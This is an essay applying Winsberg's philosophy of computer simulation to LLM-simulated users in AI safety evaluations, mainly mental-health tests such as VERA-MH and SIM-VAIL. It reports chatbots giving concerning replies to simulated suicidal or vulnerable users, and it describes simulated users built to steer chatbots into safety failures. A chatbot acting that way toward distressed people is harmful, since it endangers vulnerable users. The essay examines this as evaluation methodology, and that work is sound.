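# Winsberg's conditions for believing a simulation, applied to LLM-simulated users in AI safety evaluations

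## Simulated users and the claims they are used to support

A simulated user is a language model that writes the messages of a person using an AI system. Evaluators give the model a description of someone (age, illness, mood, what the person wants) and have it exchange messages with the chatbot they want to test. Safety researchers use the method mainly where a bad answer could hurt someone, most often in mental health. Developers also use it before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, has a section on the method.

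Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began using computer simulation just after the Second World War, and philosophers later began to ask when anyone should believe the results. In *A tale of two methods*, the philosopher of science Eric Winsberg (2009) answers that, roughly, a simulation deserves belief to the extent that its makers' background knowledge gives them reliable ways to model the thing they want to know about. Physicists who simulate fluids can point to a good deal of such knowledge, but it is much less obvious what knowledge the makers of simulated users can point to.

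### How an evaluation runs

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to people who may be thinking about suicide. The team first created 100 personas, the descriptions given to the model that plays the user. Clinicians set the mix at 30 personas with high suicide risk, 30 with medium risk, 30 with low risk, and 10 with none as a control group. Within each group, the team assigned other traits randomly and independently, including age, gender, money worries, social isolation and willingness to disclose. Language models then added biographical details and opening phrases, and clinicians checked the list. This procedure covers many combinations of traits, but it does not reproduce how common each combination is among people who use chatbots, and the 30% share of high-risk users is a design choice.

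Next, a language model plays the persona. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, write the task as a probability distribution:

P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ)

Here uₜ is the user's next message, Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to that point and Ψ is the persona. The model generates a message that is likely given the conversation and the persona, the tested system replies, the reply is added to the conversation, and the cycle repeats. Because the model samples each message from a distribution, the same persona can lead to different conversations on different runs. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona with at most 30 turns each, for a total of 200 conversations per chatbot.

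The tested system is the chatbot under evaluation. It receives the simulated user's messages through a programming interface and answers them.

Finally, a judge scores the conversation. In VERA-MH, the judge is another language model, which answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious faults. The questions include whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them and pointed the user to human help. A judge can also be a person or a simple rule. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service systems, a program checks whether the airline's or shop's database ends up in the expected state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines this test.

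Evaluators have tested the judges carefully. Clinicians who applied the VERA-MH questions to the same conversations agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, and the model judges agreed with the clinicians at least as well. This is good evidence for the scoring, but the conversations were all simulated, so it doesn't show whether a person in crisis would have written the patient's half.

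Some simulated users are instructed to provoke safety failures. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, a test that combines five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intentions, such as seeking approval for a risky action, to produce 30 user profiles. The team ran each profile three times against each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The model playing the user was instructed to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure. A conversation ended when that model judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns.

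### Why evaluators simulate the user

The plainest reason to simulate users is ethical. Testing directly whether a chatbot encourages suicidal people to harm themselves would put those people at risk. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that simulation allows tests that would be unethical or infeasible with real people. Having volunteers play suicidal users could avoid part of the problem, but Belli and colleagues rejected this option because it raises its own ethical questions, is expensive and does not scale. They also rejected fixed scripts, because a script cannot respond to what the chatbot has just written, and a user may disclose suicidal thoughts only in passing and after many turns.

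Simulated users also allow larger evaluations. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured dozens of models on 14 behaviours. A study of that size would be hard to run with people, and even harder to repeat each time new models are released.

Simulation also lets evaluators test every system with the same set of personas. Human testers do this less well because they tire, improvise, and may settle on stereotyped lines of attack. Simulated runs still vary. In SIM-VAIL, a single run had a reliability of 0.75, where 1 would mean that repeated runs perfectly preserved the differences between test conditions. Averaging three runs raised the reliability to 0.9.

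These motives are common in the rest of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* explains that researchers usually turn to simulation when data are sparse and they can't run the experiment or make the observation itself, for reasons of principle, practice or ethics. But the main way to check a simulation is to compare it with observations, and these tend to be scarce where people most want a simulation, as with conversations with people in a mental-health crisis.

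### Stand-in and target

Winsberg imagines two physicists who want to learn about the supersonic jets of gas that form near black holes. One sends shock waves through a tank of fluid, and the other runs a fluid model on a computer. Neither has a jet to work with, so each manipulates a stand-in, which Winsberg calls the "object" of the investigation. The jets they want to learn about are the target. Experimenters often use stand-ins, as Mendel did when he bred peas to learn about heredity in general.

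A result has internal validity when it is true of the stand-in itself and not distorted by outside interference. It has external validity when it also holds, in the relevant respects, for the target.

In a test with simulated users, the stand-in is the user-playing model together with the tested system, and the target is people using the deployed system. (Safety researchers often call the tested system "the target", which can be confusing.) Mundane problems can threaten internal validity. When Belli and colleagues ran their test on OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the models used up the default output limit on internal reasoning and returned no results, so the team raised the limit. A less careful team might have recorded the missing responses as indifference to a suicidal user, which would have been false even of the stand-in.

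External validity is harder to establish, and Winsberg distinguishes experiments from simulations by how researchers argue for it. The physicist with the tank argues that the fluid and the gas jet are the same kind of thing in the relevant respects. The physicist with the computer cannot say this of her computer, so she has to argue that she knows how to build good models of gas jets, drawing on theory, intuition about the subject and computational techniques that have worked before.

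Winsberg was writing about fluids and black holes, so applying his distinction to chatbots extends his account, though it applies fairly naturally. Part of the evaluation is an experiment, because the tested system is real and anyone can find out how GPT-5 replies to a message by sending it, without a theory of how GPT-5 works. The user, however, is simulated by a language model with a persona, and trusting that simulation depends on knowing how to model people. Winsberg allowed that there might be some rare borderline or hybrid cases, and this looks like one. Zhou and colleagues in effect separated the two parts of τ-bench when they replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, across 165 tasks, and left the customer-service system and the scoring rule unchanged.

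The chatbot in these tests is real, but it may differ from the product people use, so even the experimental part needs an argument that its results apply to that product. Weilnhammer and colleagues reached the chatbots through programming interfaces, so their results don't reflect the system prompts, safety filters and memory of past chats that a consumer product may add. VERA-MH likewise leaves out pop-ups and any procedure for passing a user on to a human.

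An evaluator also can't trust the chatbot's half of the transcript while reserving judgement on the user's half, because what the tested system writes depends on what it has just read. Weilnhammer and colleagues showed this by swapping in a calmer version of the user message that preceded a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply, then generating the reply again. The new replies were markedly less concerning. So if simulated users write in ways that people don't, the error will affect the chatbot's replies too.

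### Four claims and 10,000 simulated patients

In a hypothetical case, a company tests a health chatbot on 10,000 simulated patients, each with an illness that requires seeing a doctor the same day. In 12% of the conversations, the chatbot gives poor advice and the simulated patient then decides to stay home. What can the company infer from this about real patients?

The answer depends on which of four claims the company wants to support:

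1. **The system can fail in a certain way.** Some message that a patient might plausibly send leads this chatbot to give poor advice.
2. **System A fails less than system B.** This adds a comparison, so the simulated patients have to be a fair test of both systems, even if they are odd in other respects.
3. **The system will fail at a certain rate in use.** This adds a number about the world. The simulated patients now have to write as real ones do, and each sort of patient has to turn up about as often as in life.
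4. **People will be affected in a certain way.** This adds what people do after reading the reply, and what happens to them as a result. None of that takes place inside the chatbot.

The order is a rough guide to how much the simulation has to get right. In his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Winsberg takes the question about any simulation to be whether it is accurate enough for its intended purpose. Following the philosopher Wendy Parker, he grants that detailed quantitative predictions might call for stricter standards than conclusions about general, qualitative behaviour.

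Published evaluations mostly try to support the first two claims. In OpenAI's tests with adversarial simulated users, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.913 on self-harm, against 0.924 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.842 for the older GPT-5.1 Instant. These scores are easy to interpret as a comparison between models. But each score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy under pressure from a user built to provoke violations, so 0.913 does not mean that 8.7% of distressed users get a harmful answer. OpenAI also monitored the model in live trials, saw no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate the disparities between the two kinds of testing.

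Comparisons between models can be unstable too. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score for concerning behaviour, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the user and scored individual turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored whole conversations, so Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both user and judge. The score rose to 1.9. They still count Claude as the safest of the nine models, since the runner-up had scored 3.02. That is reasonable, but the 3.02 comes from the original setup, and a better check would retest the runner-up with GPT-5 too. Claude's score changed considerably under the new setup, and because the simulated user and the judge changed together, nobody can tell which of them caused the change.

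The people who run these tests are often careful about the third claim. When the University of Oxford announced SIM-VAIL, it warned against reading the findings as estimates of how often concerning interactions occur in ordinary use, because the test deliberately puts chatbots under stress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about tests of how the model treats users under 18. Those tests draw on difficult examples from real use, and even real messages can't be used to estimate how often a problem occurs if they were selected for difficulty.

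Researchers are not always careful about these claims. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a "risk floor" and add that even a modest risk per conversation matters when millions of people use chatbots. The results support a risk floor if the term means that at least these kinds of failure exist. They don't establish a minimum frequency, because a simulated user told to provoke failures could easily produce more of them than ordinary people would. On the fourth claim, the same researchers say explicitly that SIM-VAIL makes no clinical predictions about individual users.

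The 12% in the invented case looks solid partly because it comes from 10,000 conversations. If the conversations are independent, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11.4% to 12.6%. That interval estimates the rate the company would find if it ran many more of the same simulations, not the rate among real patients.

Suppose the chatbot gave poor advice in 2,000 of the conversations, and 1,200 of those simulated patients stayed at home. The 12% is then 20% times 60%. The 20% comes from a real chatbot responding to simulated messages, and the 60% comes only from a language model's decisions about whether to stay at home. If real patients described their symptoms more vaguely and got poor advice twice as often, the result would be 24%. If they wrote just like the simulated ones but followed poor advice half as often,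 it would be 6%. The company could not learn which of these is true of real patients by simulating another million.

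## Winsberg's account of when a simulation deserves belief

A simulated storm can match every reading from the weather stations and still be wrong about the winds inside the cloud, where nobody had an instrument. Because observations can't check every part of a simulation, Winsberg thinks much of the reason to believe it comes from what its makers knew before they ran it.

### From a theory to a result

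Meteorologists who simulate a storm start from the theory of fluids, in particular the Navier–Stokes equations, which relate changes in a fluid's motion to the forces acting on it. Nobody can solve these equations on paper for most real flows, and Winsberg points out that until they are solved, they don't describe how the system will actually behave. So meteorologists divide the air into a grid of cells and time into short steps, and a computer calculates the state of each cell from the step before. Processes inside clouds are often too small for the grid, so they replace these with a simpler formula that estimates their overall effect. The finished program resembles the original equations but also contains many choices that don't follow from the theory of fluids.

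Philosophers of science had written much more about how evidence supports a theory than about how an accepted theory supports a claim about a particular event, such as a storm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Winsberg argued that any explanation of this second kind of reasoning has to account for three features: it is, in his terms, downward, motley and autonomous.

The reasoning is downward because it starts with an accepted theory and moves to a claim about a particular case. This step needs its own justification because the theory doesn't settle every modelling choice, although philosophers had often assumed the step was simple deduction. In an example of Winsberg's that the philosophers Frigg and Reiss discuss in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, the theory of fluids doesn't settle which mathematical function to use for the energy inside a grid cell, so the modeller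 has to choose one and can choose badly.

Winsberg calls the epistemology of simulation motley because a simulation's results depend on theory and on many other ingredients, including approximations, methods of calculation, outright fictions, computer hardware and a lot of trial and error. Some of the assumptions even contradict the theory the modeller started from.

It is autonomous because comparison with observations can't by itself settle whether to believe the simulation. Modellers still compare their results with whatever data exist, and they sometimes test one part of a simulation separately against an experiment.

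Simulated users are autonomous in this sense. They are also motley, since the simulated patients in VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, depend on a trained language model, random assignment and clinicians' judgement. But "downward" describes them poorly, because nobody starts from an accepted theory of how people write to chatbots and works down to the message a particular patient would send.

### What separates a simulation from an experiment

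Winsberg describes two physicists who want to learn about jets of gas near black holes, one using a tank of fluid and the other a computer. Neither controls the jets themselves, so it is hard to say that the first studies nature while the second only studies a model. Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch, who wrote a textbook on simulation for social scientists, made roughly that distinction. In their view, an experimenter controls the actual object of interest and a simulator does not.

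Winsberg replies that the physicist with the tank also has only a stand-in for the target. Both physicists have to argue that their stand-in is informative about the target, even if the argument is just that the stand-in is an instance of it.

He also argues that the physicist with the computer manipulates the computer, not a model. The model that inspired her program is abstract, and nobody can manipulate an abstract thing. The hardware is not incidental, because no program runs without a machine, and changing what the program does means changing the machine's physical state.

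The ordinary view still has some merit. Peschard (2011), in a review of Winsberg's book *Science in the Age of Computer Simulation*, argues that an experiment is primarily a way to learn about the thing one manipulates. A biologist who experiments on worms learns about worms, whatever she later concludes about other animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this dispute as mainly a difference of emphasis, and Winsberg allows that in some experiments the stand-in and the target are the same thing. Peschard's point applies well to the tested system, which evaluators study directly.

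A more promising way to distinguish the two physicists is by what their stand-ins are made of, an idea that Herbert Simon suggested and Francesco Guala and Mary Morgan developed. The tank contains real fluids flowing past each other at supersonic speed, with the same causes acting on them as in a jet, such as viscosity and the conservation of momentum, while the computer is made of silicon and wire. On this view, the stand-in in an experiment has a deep material similarity to the target, whereas the similarity in a simulation is only abstract and formal.

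Winsberg thinks this fails too. Engineers use silicon computers to simulate new silicon devices. Although the computer and the device share a material, the engineers are plainly running a simulation, and it would run equally well on a gallium arsenide computer. Any two objects are materially similar in some ways and different in others.

The definition also implies that no experiment can use a bad stand-in, because an investigation counts as an experiment only when the right similarity really holds. Galileo used a weight dropped from the mast of a moving ship to draw conclusions about a weight dropped from a tower on a rotating earth. A critic could have doubted that the same causes were at work in both. On the material view, the two would disagree about whether Galileo had done an experiment at all, which seems the wrong description of their dispute.

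Wendy Parker proposed a repair, in which experimenters merely *aim* for relevant material similarity and simulators aim for relevant formal similarity. Winsberg answers that formal similarity between two physical things is a confused idea, because any two complicated things share some forms and differ in others. For example, physicists sometimes use a laboratory fluid to simulate a black hole. When they call the two formally similar, they can only mean that their best mathematical models of them are similar.

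Roush (2017) rejects this last argument in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*. She finds the distinction between form and material clear enough, since a wooden camshaft has the same form as a steel one and a different material. But she agrees that shared material doesn't make an inference trustworthy, because a rubber ball and a rubber tyre behave very differently.

Both physicists hope that their stand-in will behave like a jet of gas, but Winsberg says they have different grounds for that hope. One relies on the stand-in and the jet being the same kind of thing, and the other on reliable principles for building models of jets. On his account, an investigation is a simulation when the case for its external validity depends on such principles.

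Winsberg rejected the simpler formula that a simulator needs to trust a model of the target. Experimenters also need some model of the target, if only to judge that it is the same kind of thing as their sample. Simulators often have no trusted model when they begin, because building one is the hard part of the job. At that stage, they need to know how to build one.

Experimenters also use knowledge about modelling, but to defend internal validity. The physicist with the tank has to understand the tank well enough to shield it from outside interference, while the physicist with the computer has to understand jets, because that understanding is her reason for thinking the results apply to them.

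The definition concerns what investigators rely on, so someone who relies on worthless principles to draw conclusions about the world has still run a simulation, though nobody should believe it. Winsberg adds that belief in a result should also depend on how skilfully people use what they know.

### The three kinds of background knowledge

Winsberg describes three kinds of knowledge that people who simulate fluids can draw on, which he calls "principles for model building". The first is sound theory, which guides the construction of the model. The second is sound intuition about the subject. For example, someone simulating a river might assume that its flow stays close to a steady state, and that assumption is only as reliable as their judgment of the river. The third is knowledge of computational techniques that have worked before, such as artificial viscosity, a deliberate distortion of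 the fluid that improves the results.

Each of these three kinds of knowledge can give strong or weak support. Winsberg never says that a simulation must have all three or that having all three is enough, and he adds that there may well be other kinds. It would therefore be a mistake to score simulated users on each kind and add up the scores. He does require investigators to have reliable principles for modelling the specific features of the target that they want to learn about. A modeller might, for example, know a lot about how patients describe a headache but very little about how they respond to being told not to worry.

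When the principles behind a simulation are strong, it can give better grounds for a conclusion than an experiment. For example, Winsberg thinks a careful calculation of the planets' orbits from Newton's laws tells us more reliably about the solar system than almost any experiment he can imagine, because the knowledge behind the calculation is practically beyond dispute.

Systems at the other extreme are poorly understood. Winsberg quotes the meteorologist George Platzman, who told a 1960 conference in Tokyo that machines were a practical way to model systems whose dynamics scientists understood fairly well. He thought ordinary experiments were very effective for systems that scientists were still far from understanding that well. People in conversation seem much more like these poorly understood systems than like planets, though this could vary by question.

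Winsberg argues that scientists don't commit to a modelling principle until they have tested it against experiments and observations. In this sense experiments come before simulations, even if some simulations are now more reliable than some experiments. This helps explain how a result can deserve belief when there are no data to check it against. For example, astronomers can't yet observe where Mars will be in 2300, but they have checked the laws they use to predict its position against many observations of planets.

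It also follows that a simulation can't ordinarily test the assumptions that went into it. Suppose evaluators instruct a simulated user to hide suicidal thoughts until late in the conversation, and it does. They may learn how a chatbot handles late disclosure, but not when real people disclose such thoughts.

### Objections to the account

Frigg and Reiss think that philosophers have made too much of simulation and that it raises few if any new philosophical problems. Scientists also use approximations and unrealistic assumptions when they work with pencil and paper, as when physicists treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. They constantly use stand-ins too, from mice in cancer research to the small group of patients in a clinical trial.

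Frigg and Reiss consider three ways to understand the claim that simulation is downward, motley and autonomous. If Winsberg is only describing how modellers arrive at their results, he is right, but other philosophers had already described ordinary models in this way. If he means that these features *justify* the results, he is wrong. Economists' "real business cycle" models start from theory, are not purely models of the data and include many simplifications, but are not generally regarded as reliable. The third reading, which Winsberg told Frigg and Reiss was the one he meant, is that a theory of knowledge has to explain how results with these features can be justified. They agree that such an explanation is needed, but say that complex models of every sort need one too.

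Winsberg's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that the combination of all three features was new. Humphreys (2009) likewise argued in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that simulation brings new issues into the philosophy of science. But someone deciding whether to believe a result doesn't need to settle this question, since an old problem is no easier to solve than a new one. The business cycle models are more useful here, because they show that being downward, motley and autonomous is not in itself a reason to believe a simulation. These features describe the difficulty, and support for the result has to come from the principles.

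Another complaint is that the account fits only physics. Parker made it about the three features, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts it. Social scientists often build simulations without any established quantitative theory. For example, Thomas Schelling put squares of two colours on a grid and gave each a preference about the colours of its neighbours. Even mild preferences led to complete segregation after several rounds. It isn't clear whether this result explains why real cities are segregated or only shows one way segregation could arise.

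Winsberg anticipated this criticism in a footnote to "A Tale of Two Methods". He concedes that his account is perhaps "a bit physics-centric" and that basic theory almost certainly plays a larger part in the physical sciences than elsewhere. But he thinks most simulations rely on some mixture of theory, intuitive or speculative acquaintance with the subject, and well-tried computational methods. If some discipline turns out to be an exception, he trusts that one can work out what counts as a model-building principle there in a similar way.

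This reply makes the account easy to extend to simulated users, but also less demanding. If nearly anything can count as a principle for model building, nearly every simulator can claim to have some. The account still requires the principles to be *reliable*, and Winsberg thinks that people have to establish this by experiment and observation. A clinician's sense of how depressed patients talk could count as a principle, but an evaluator who relies on it should be able to say what has shown it to be right.

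Parker also objects that the three features leave out what a simulation is for. She develops her own view in *Model Evaluation* (2020), arguing that people should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose rather than whether observations have confirmed it in general. Most models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, so a model's success in one use may be weak evidence that it will succeed in the next.

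Parker distinguishes two senses of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose that time. It is adequate for a *type* of use if such uses are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of the storm surges that hurricanes cause along the US coast. It is meant to let forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, following their usual method in normal conditions, predict correctly whether the water will exceed dangerous levels at certain places in the next 48 hours. One correct forecast would make the model adequate in that instance, but to be adequate for the forecasters' regular work, it has to be right nearly every time.

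The model's resemblance to the target is only part of this. Parker writes that a model has to suit the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the purpose jointly. Here "user" means the person using the model, such as a forecaster. Very accurate equations can still fail to explain anything to scientists who can't follow them. A simplification that is harmless with one method of estimating the starting conditions can be ruinous with another if it amplifies the second method's usual errors.

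A persona works rather like a set of starting conditions. If a team's personas describe patients as more open about their feelings than real patients are, a language model that follows instructions closely will reproduce the mistake. The same model might do well with better personas. So whether a language model is a good simulated user also depends on who wrote the personas and what the evaluators want to find out.

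Parker's view and Winsberg's complement each other. A simulation's purpose determines how good it has to be, and background knowledge provides reasons to think it is that good. An evaluator therefore needs more background knowledge to estimate how often a chatbot fails than to show that it can fail.

### Verification and validation

Engineers and climate scientists usually divide the question of whether to trust a simulation into two parts. Verification is the mathematical part. It asks whether the computer's output is close to the true solution of the equations that the modellers chose, and whether the code carries out the intended calculation. Validation is the empirical part, and asks whether the chosen model represents the target well enough for the purpose. In a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from an engineer named Roy, verification is "solving the chosen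 equations correctly" and validation is "choosing the correct equations in the first place". (One sentence in the encyclopedia's entry reverses the two, calling verification empirical and validation mathematical. The definitions given elsewhere in the entry are the standard ones.)

To verify a simulation, modellers can compare its output with exact solutions worked out on paper. They can also make the grid finer and check whether the results converge. To validate it, they mainly compare its output with observations.

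According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Winsberg thinks it is misleading to treat checking the mathematics and checking the model as independent jobs. Modellers usually compromise between the equations that best describe the phenomenon and those a computer can handle, so the equations they choose seldom have strong support of their own. Exact solutions are also usually unavailable for the cases of interest, since their absence is often the reason for using a computer. Either check alone would therefore give fairly weak grounds for belief.

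Sometimes the equations and the method of calculation aren't separate. Modellers may choose equations partly because they cancel out errors that the grid introduces, then adjust the equations and the method together until the results look right. It is then unclear what it would mean to verify the calculation first and validate the model later. As Peschard summarises Winsberg's position, the real problem for a simulator is whether the results are informative about the world, not whether they solve the original equations.

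Frigg and Reiss agree that practising scientists do the two jobs together, but want to keep the two questions separate. If a simulation fails to match the data, its makers need to know whether to correct the calculation or the model. If it does match, they still need to know why, because a mistake in the calculation may cancel a mistake in the model, and the two may no longer cancel when they apply the simulation to a case without data.

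Their argument is strong, and Winsberg doesn't need to reject it. He finds the distinction useful but objects to treating it as a description of two separate procedures. Frigg and Reiss concede that modellers often can't test the calculation and the model independently. They recognise this as a version of the Duhem problem. When several assumptions jointly produce a prediction that fails, the failure alone doesn't show which one is wrong. They also accept that the problem takes a new form here, because when someone can solve a model on paper, a failed prediction normally does indicate a fault in the model.

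The two questions are especially hard to separate for simulated users. Evaluators can verify the software around the language model, such as by checking that each message reaches the right system and that no reply gets lost. But nobody has written equations describing a patient for the language model to solve. Suppose a persona describes a withdrawn teenager, and the model writes long, well-organised paragraphs. One evaluator might say that the model failed to carry out the persona, a failure of verification. Another might say that the model carried out the persona as written, but that the persona left out how withdrawn teenagers write, a failure of validation. With no exact solution to consult, they would have to look at how withdrawn teenagers actually write.

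Errors that cancel could also cause practical problems. Suppose simulated customers are more patient than real ones but describe their problems less clearly. The first error makes a customer-service system look better and the second makes it look worse, so its success rate could match the rate with real customers. An evaluator who saw only the matching rates might trust the same method to simulate people in a mental-health crisis, where the two errors could have quite different effects.

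### Is a simulated user the same kind of thing as a person?

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, which suggests a defence of simulated users that doesn't depend on principles for model building. Simulated users' messages may be informative about people's messages because both are the same kind of thing, just as the fluid in the tank and the gas in the jet are both fluids. If so, a test with simulated users would be closer to an experiment on people than to a simulation of them.

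Roush explains what an investigator gains from such an argument. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden reported that some of the alpha particles they shot at thin gold foil bounced back. The result depended on how positive charge was distributed inside an atom, which they didn't know. They didn't need to, because the gold atoms in the foil had the same distribution as other gold atoms and scattered the particles accordingly. Someone with the same knowledge who simulated the experiment would have had to guess the distribution, and the result would have depended on the guess. Roush concludes that, with equal skill and background knowledge, an experiment is better than a simulation whenever something unknown helps to determine the answer.

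She adds the condition that the sample and the target must belong to a kind whose members share the *unknown* properties that determine the answer. Gold atoms meet this condition extremely well. Human beings meet it only for some questions. Human livers don't all respond to a drug in the same way, for example, so researchers may have to narrow the kind to men aged 40 to 55 who have hepatitis, or to those who don't. The kind can also be artificial. Testers' ratings of a few tyres apply to other tyres of the same model because the factory makes them all alike. The system tested in a chatbot evaluation is also a good example, provided that it matches the product people use.

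The argument has some appeal for simulated users because language models differ from ordinary simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists mostly use simulations when they can assume established theory and causal connections to some extent, and often use machine learning when they don't know the causes. A language model learns how anxious people ask questions from patterns in text, not from rules that someone programmed. Some of the patterns it learns are ones the evaluators have never noticed, so its messages could reflect facts about people that nobody put in deliberately, which makes it a little like the gold foil.

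It also matters little that a language model runs on silicon. Roush imagines aliens who look exactly like humans but are made of some other material, and who have lived among us for generations without ever behaving outside the normal human range. We could still learn about humans from behavioural experiments on a mixed sample. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, also denies that shared material always leads to better inferences, although she thinks it often helps when people know little about the target. For a new combination of drugs, she would trust trials with human volunteers more than a computer simulation of the body.

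But Roush's aliens qualify because they have behaved like humans for generations, in all the situations that human life involves. Training on human text does not give a language model such a record. The text is a trace of what people did, and a model fitted to that trace is not a person, just as a statistical model fitted to records of past storms is not a storm. Most of the text also comes from people who were not asking a chatbot for help. Developers then usually train the model further to be a helpful assistant, which is the opposite of the user's role. An evaluator could still argue that simulated and real users are alike in whatever determines their next message, but she would need evidence from comparing the two on the behaviour she wants to study.

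For now, it seems right to treat simulated users as simulations in Winsberg's sense. The appeal to human text then becomes the claim that training on text and then adding a persona is a reliable technique for building a model of a person. This technique is unusual by his standards. In his account of an ordinary computer simulation, principles for modelling the target guide the construction of a model, and the model guides the writing of the code. With a simulated patient, clinicians' knowledge of patients enters mainly through the persona and the instructions, while how the patient writes and reacts depends largely on what the language model learned in training.

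## Theory and expert knowledge behind simulated users

Storm simulations use the equations of fluid flow. A comparable theory for simulated users would take a description of a person and the conversation so far, and give the probability of each message the person might send next. No psychologist knows how to calculate these probabilities. Evaluators leave the calculation to a language model, so they need some reason to think the model gets it roughly right.

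### The argument from training data

The usual reason for believing that an LLM can simulate users is that it was trained on human text. A model that has learned how a retired farmer's writing differs from a first-year student's should be able to write roughly like either one when the prompt describes that person.

The best-known version of this argument comes from the political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues, in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They turned the answers of real participants in American election surveys into short first-person life stories, gave these to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and compared its answers with the participants' own. They were looking for what they called "algorithmic fidelity", which means that the model's output reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background that exist in particular human groups. They set four criteria:

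1. Readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
2. Readers can work out from an answer what sort of person the life story described ("backward continuity").
3. An answer follows naturally from the life story in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
4. Taken together, the answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data ("pattern correspondence").

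Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, lists the GPT-3 study among several that found correlations of 0.9 or more between simulated results and average human results. He also lists many studies that found mismatches in opinions, abilities and other behaviour.

The first three criteria concern whether single answers read well and suit the person described. Only pattern correspondence compares a simulated group with a real one, which an evaluator needs to do to learn how often something happens. The comparison must also cover the right subject, because a model that predicts how Americans vote may still describe chest pain poorly. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, say that modellers who use a language model in this way assume that its training data contain the relevant facts about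 human behaviour. That assumption has to be tested separately in each domain. The training-data argument is therefore a reason to try a language model as a simulated user, but it justifies trusting the results only where someone has compared similar results with human data.

The training text also has known gaps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, point out that most of it is English and Western, and report that models of the GPT-4 era simulated Americans more accurately than Japanese or South Africans. Much of what a model learns about a group may also come from text written by outsiders. In an example from *Position* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" when told to answer as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when told to answer as a white man. Newer models may do better, but training on more text doesn't obviously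 fix a problem caused by who wrote it.

The argument also depends on the model still writing like its training text. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 simply to continue text, whereas most of today's models go through further training to make them helpful. In a common method, developers reward the replies that people or other models prefer, and add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If p(y | x) is the original model's probability of writing y after prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is a new model π with

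π(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose that frightened patients send vague messages 90% of the time and clear ones 10% of the time, and that the original model has learned this correctly. If the reward for a clear message is higher by 3β, training multiplies the odds of a clear message by e³, or about 20. The model's share of clear messages then rises from 10% to 69%, although patients haven't changed.

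Developers mostly reward replies written as an assistant, so we can't use the formula to predict how far a simulated patient's messages will shift. But a model playing a patient is still an assistant carrying out a task, so some of its assistant habits probably carry over. Companies that sell access to models can also add hidden instructions and safety filters. Zhao and colleagues warn that these may stop a simulated person from showing the behaviour a researcher wants to study, and that they can change without notice.

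### Building psychological theory into the simulator

Psychologists have theories about why patients withdraw, panic or refuse help, and a simulator can include one. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) based the simulated patient in *SimAI* on psychological network theory, which explains behaviour by how psychological factors affect one another. For example, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about her troubles, which isolates her, and the isolation makes her more anxious.

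SimAI consists of two language models, the Observer and the Actor. The Observer turns a patient's profile into a graph. The points on the graph are emotions, thoughts, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, and the arrows show which ones cause, trigger or reinforce others. The Actor writes the patient's messages from this graph. Between 1% and 16% of the arrows start out hidden, to represent connections that the patient doesn't yet recognise or report, and the conversation can reveal them.

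To train the Actor, the team had it use the same graph in several conversations with a simulated therapist. The Observer tried to reconstruct the graph from each conversation, and the training favoured the conversations that produced the most accurate reconstructions. GPT-5 expanded 516 published psychotherapy cases into 3,096 patient profiles.

If the theory is right, a simulator like this could support conclusions that a persona alone can't, such as that a patient who comes to trust the chatbot will disclose more. But the theory is much less precise than the equations of fluid flow. An arrow from fear to poor concentration doesn't specify how frightened a patient has to be before she loses track of the conversation, or what she will type when she does, so the language model still has to fill in those details.

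It is also unclear how much of the graph comes from psychology. Clinicians chose the five types of point and decided which connections patients might not notice. But GPT-5 wrote the example graphs the Observer learned from, and a smaller version of GPT-5 judged whether the Observer's arrows were plausible. The theory is that psychological factors affect one another, but a language model largely determined which ones do so in a given patient.

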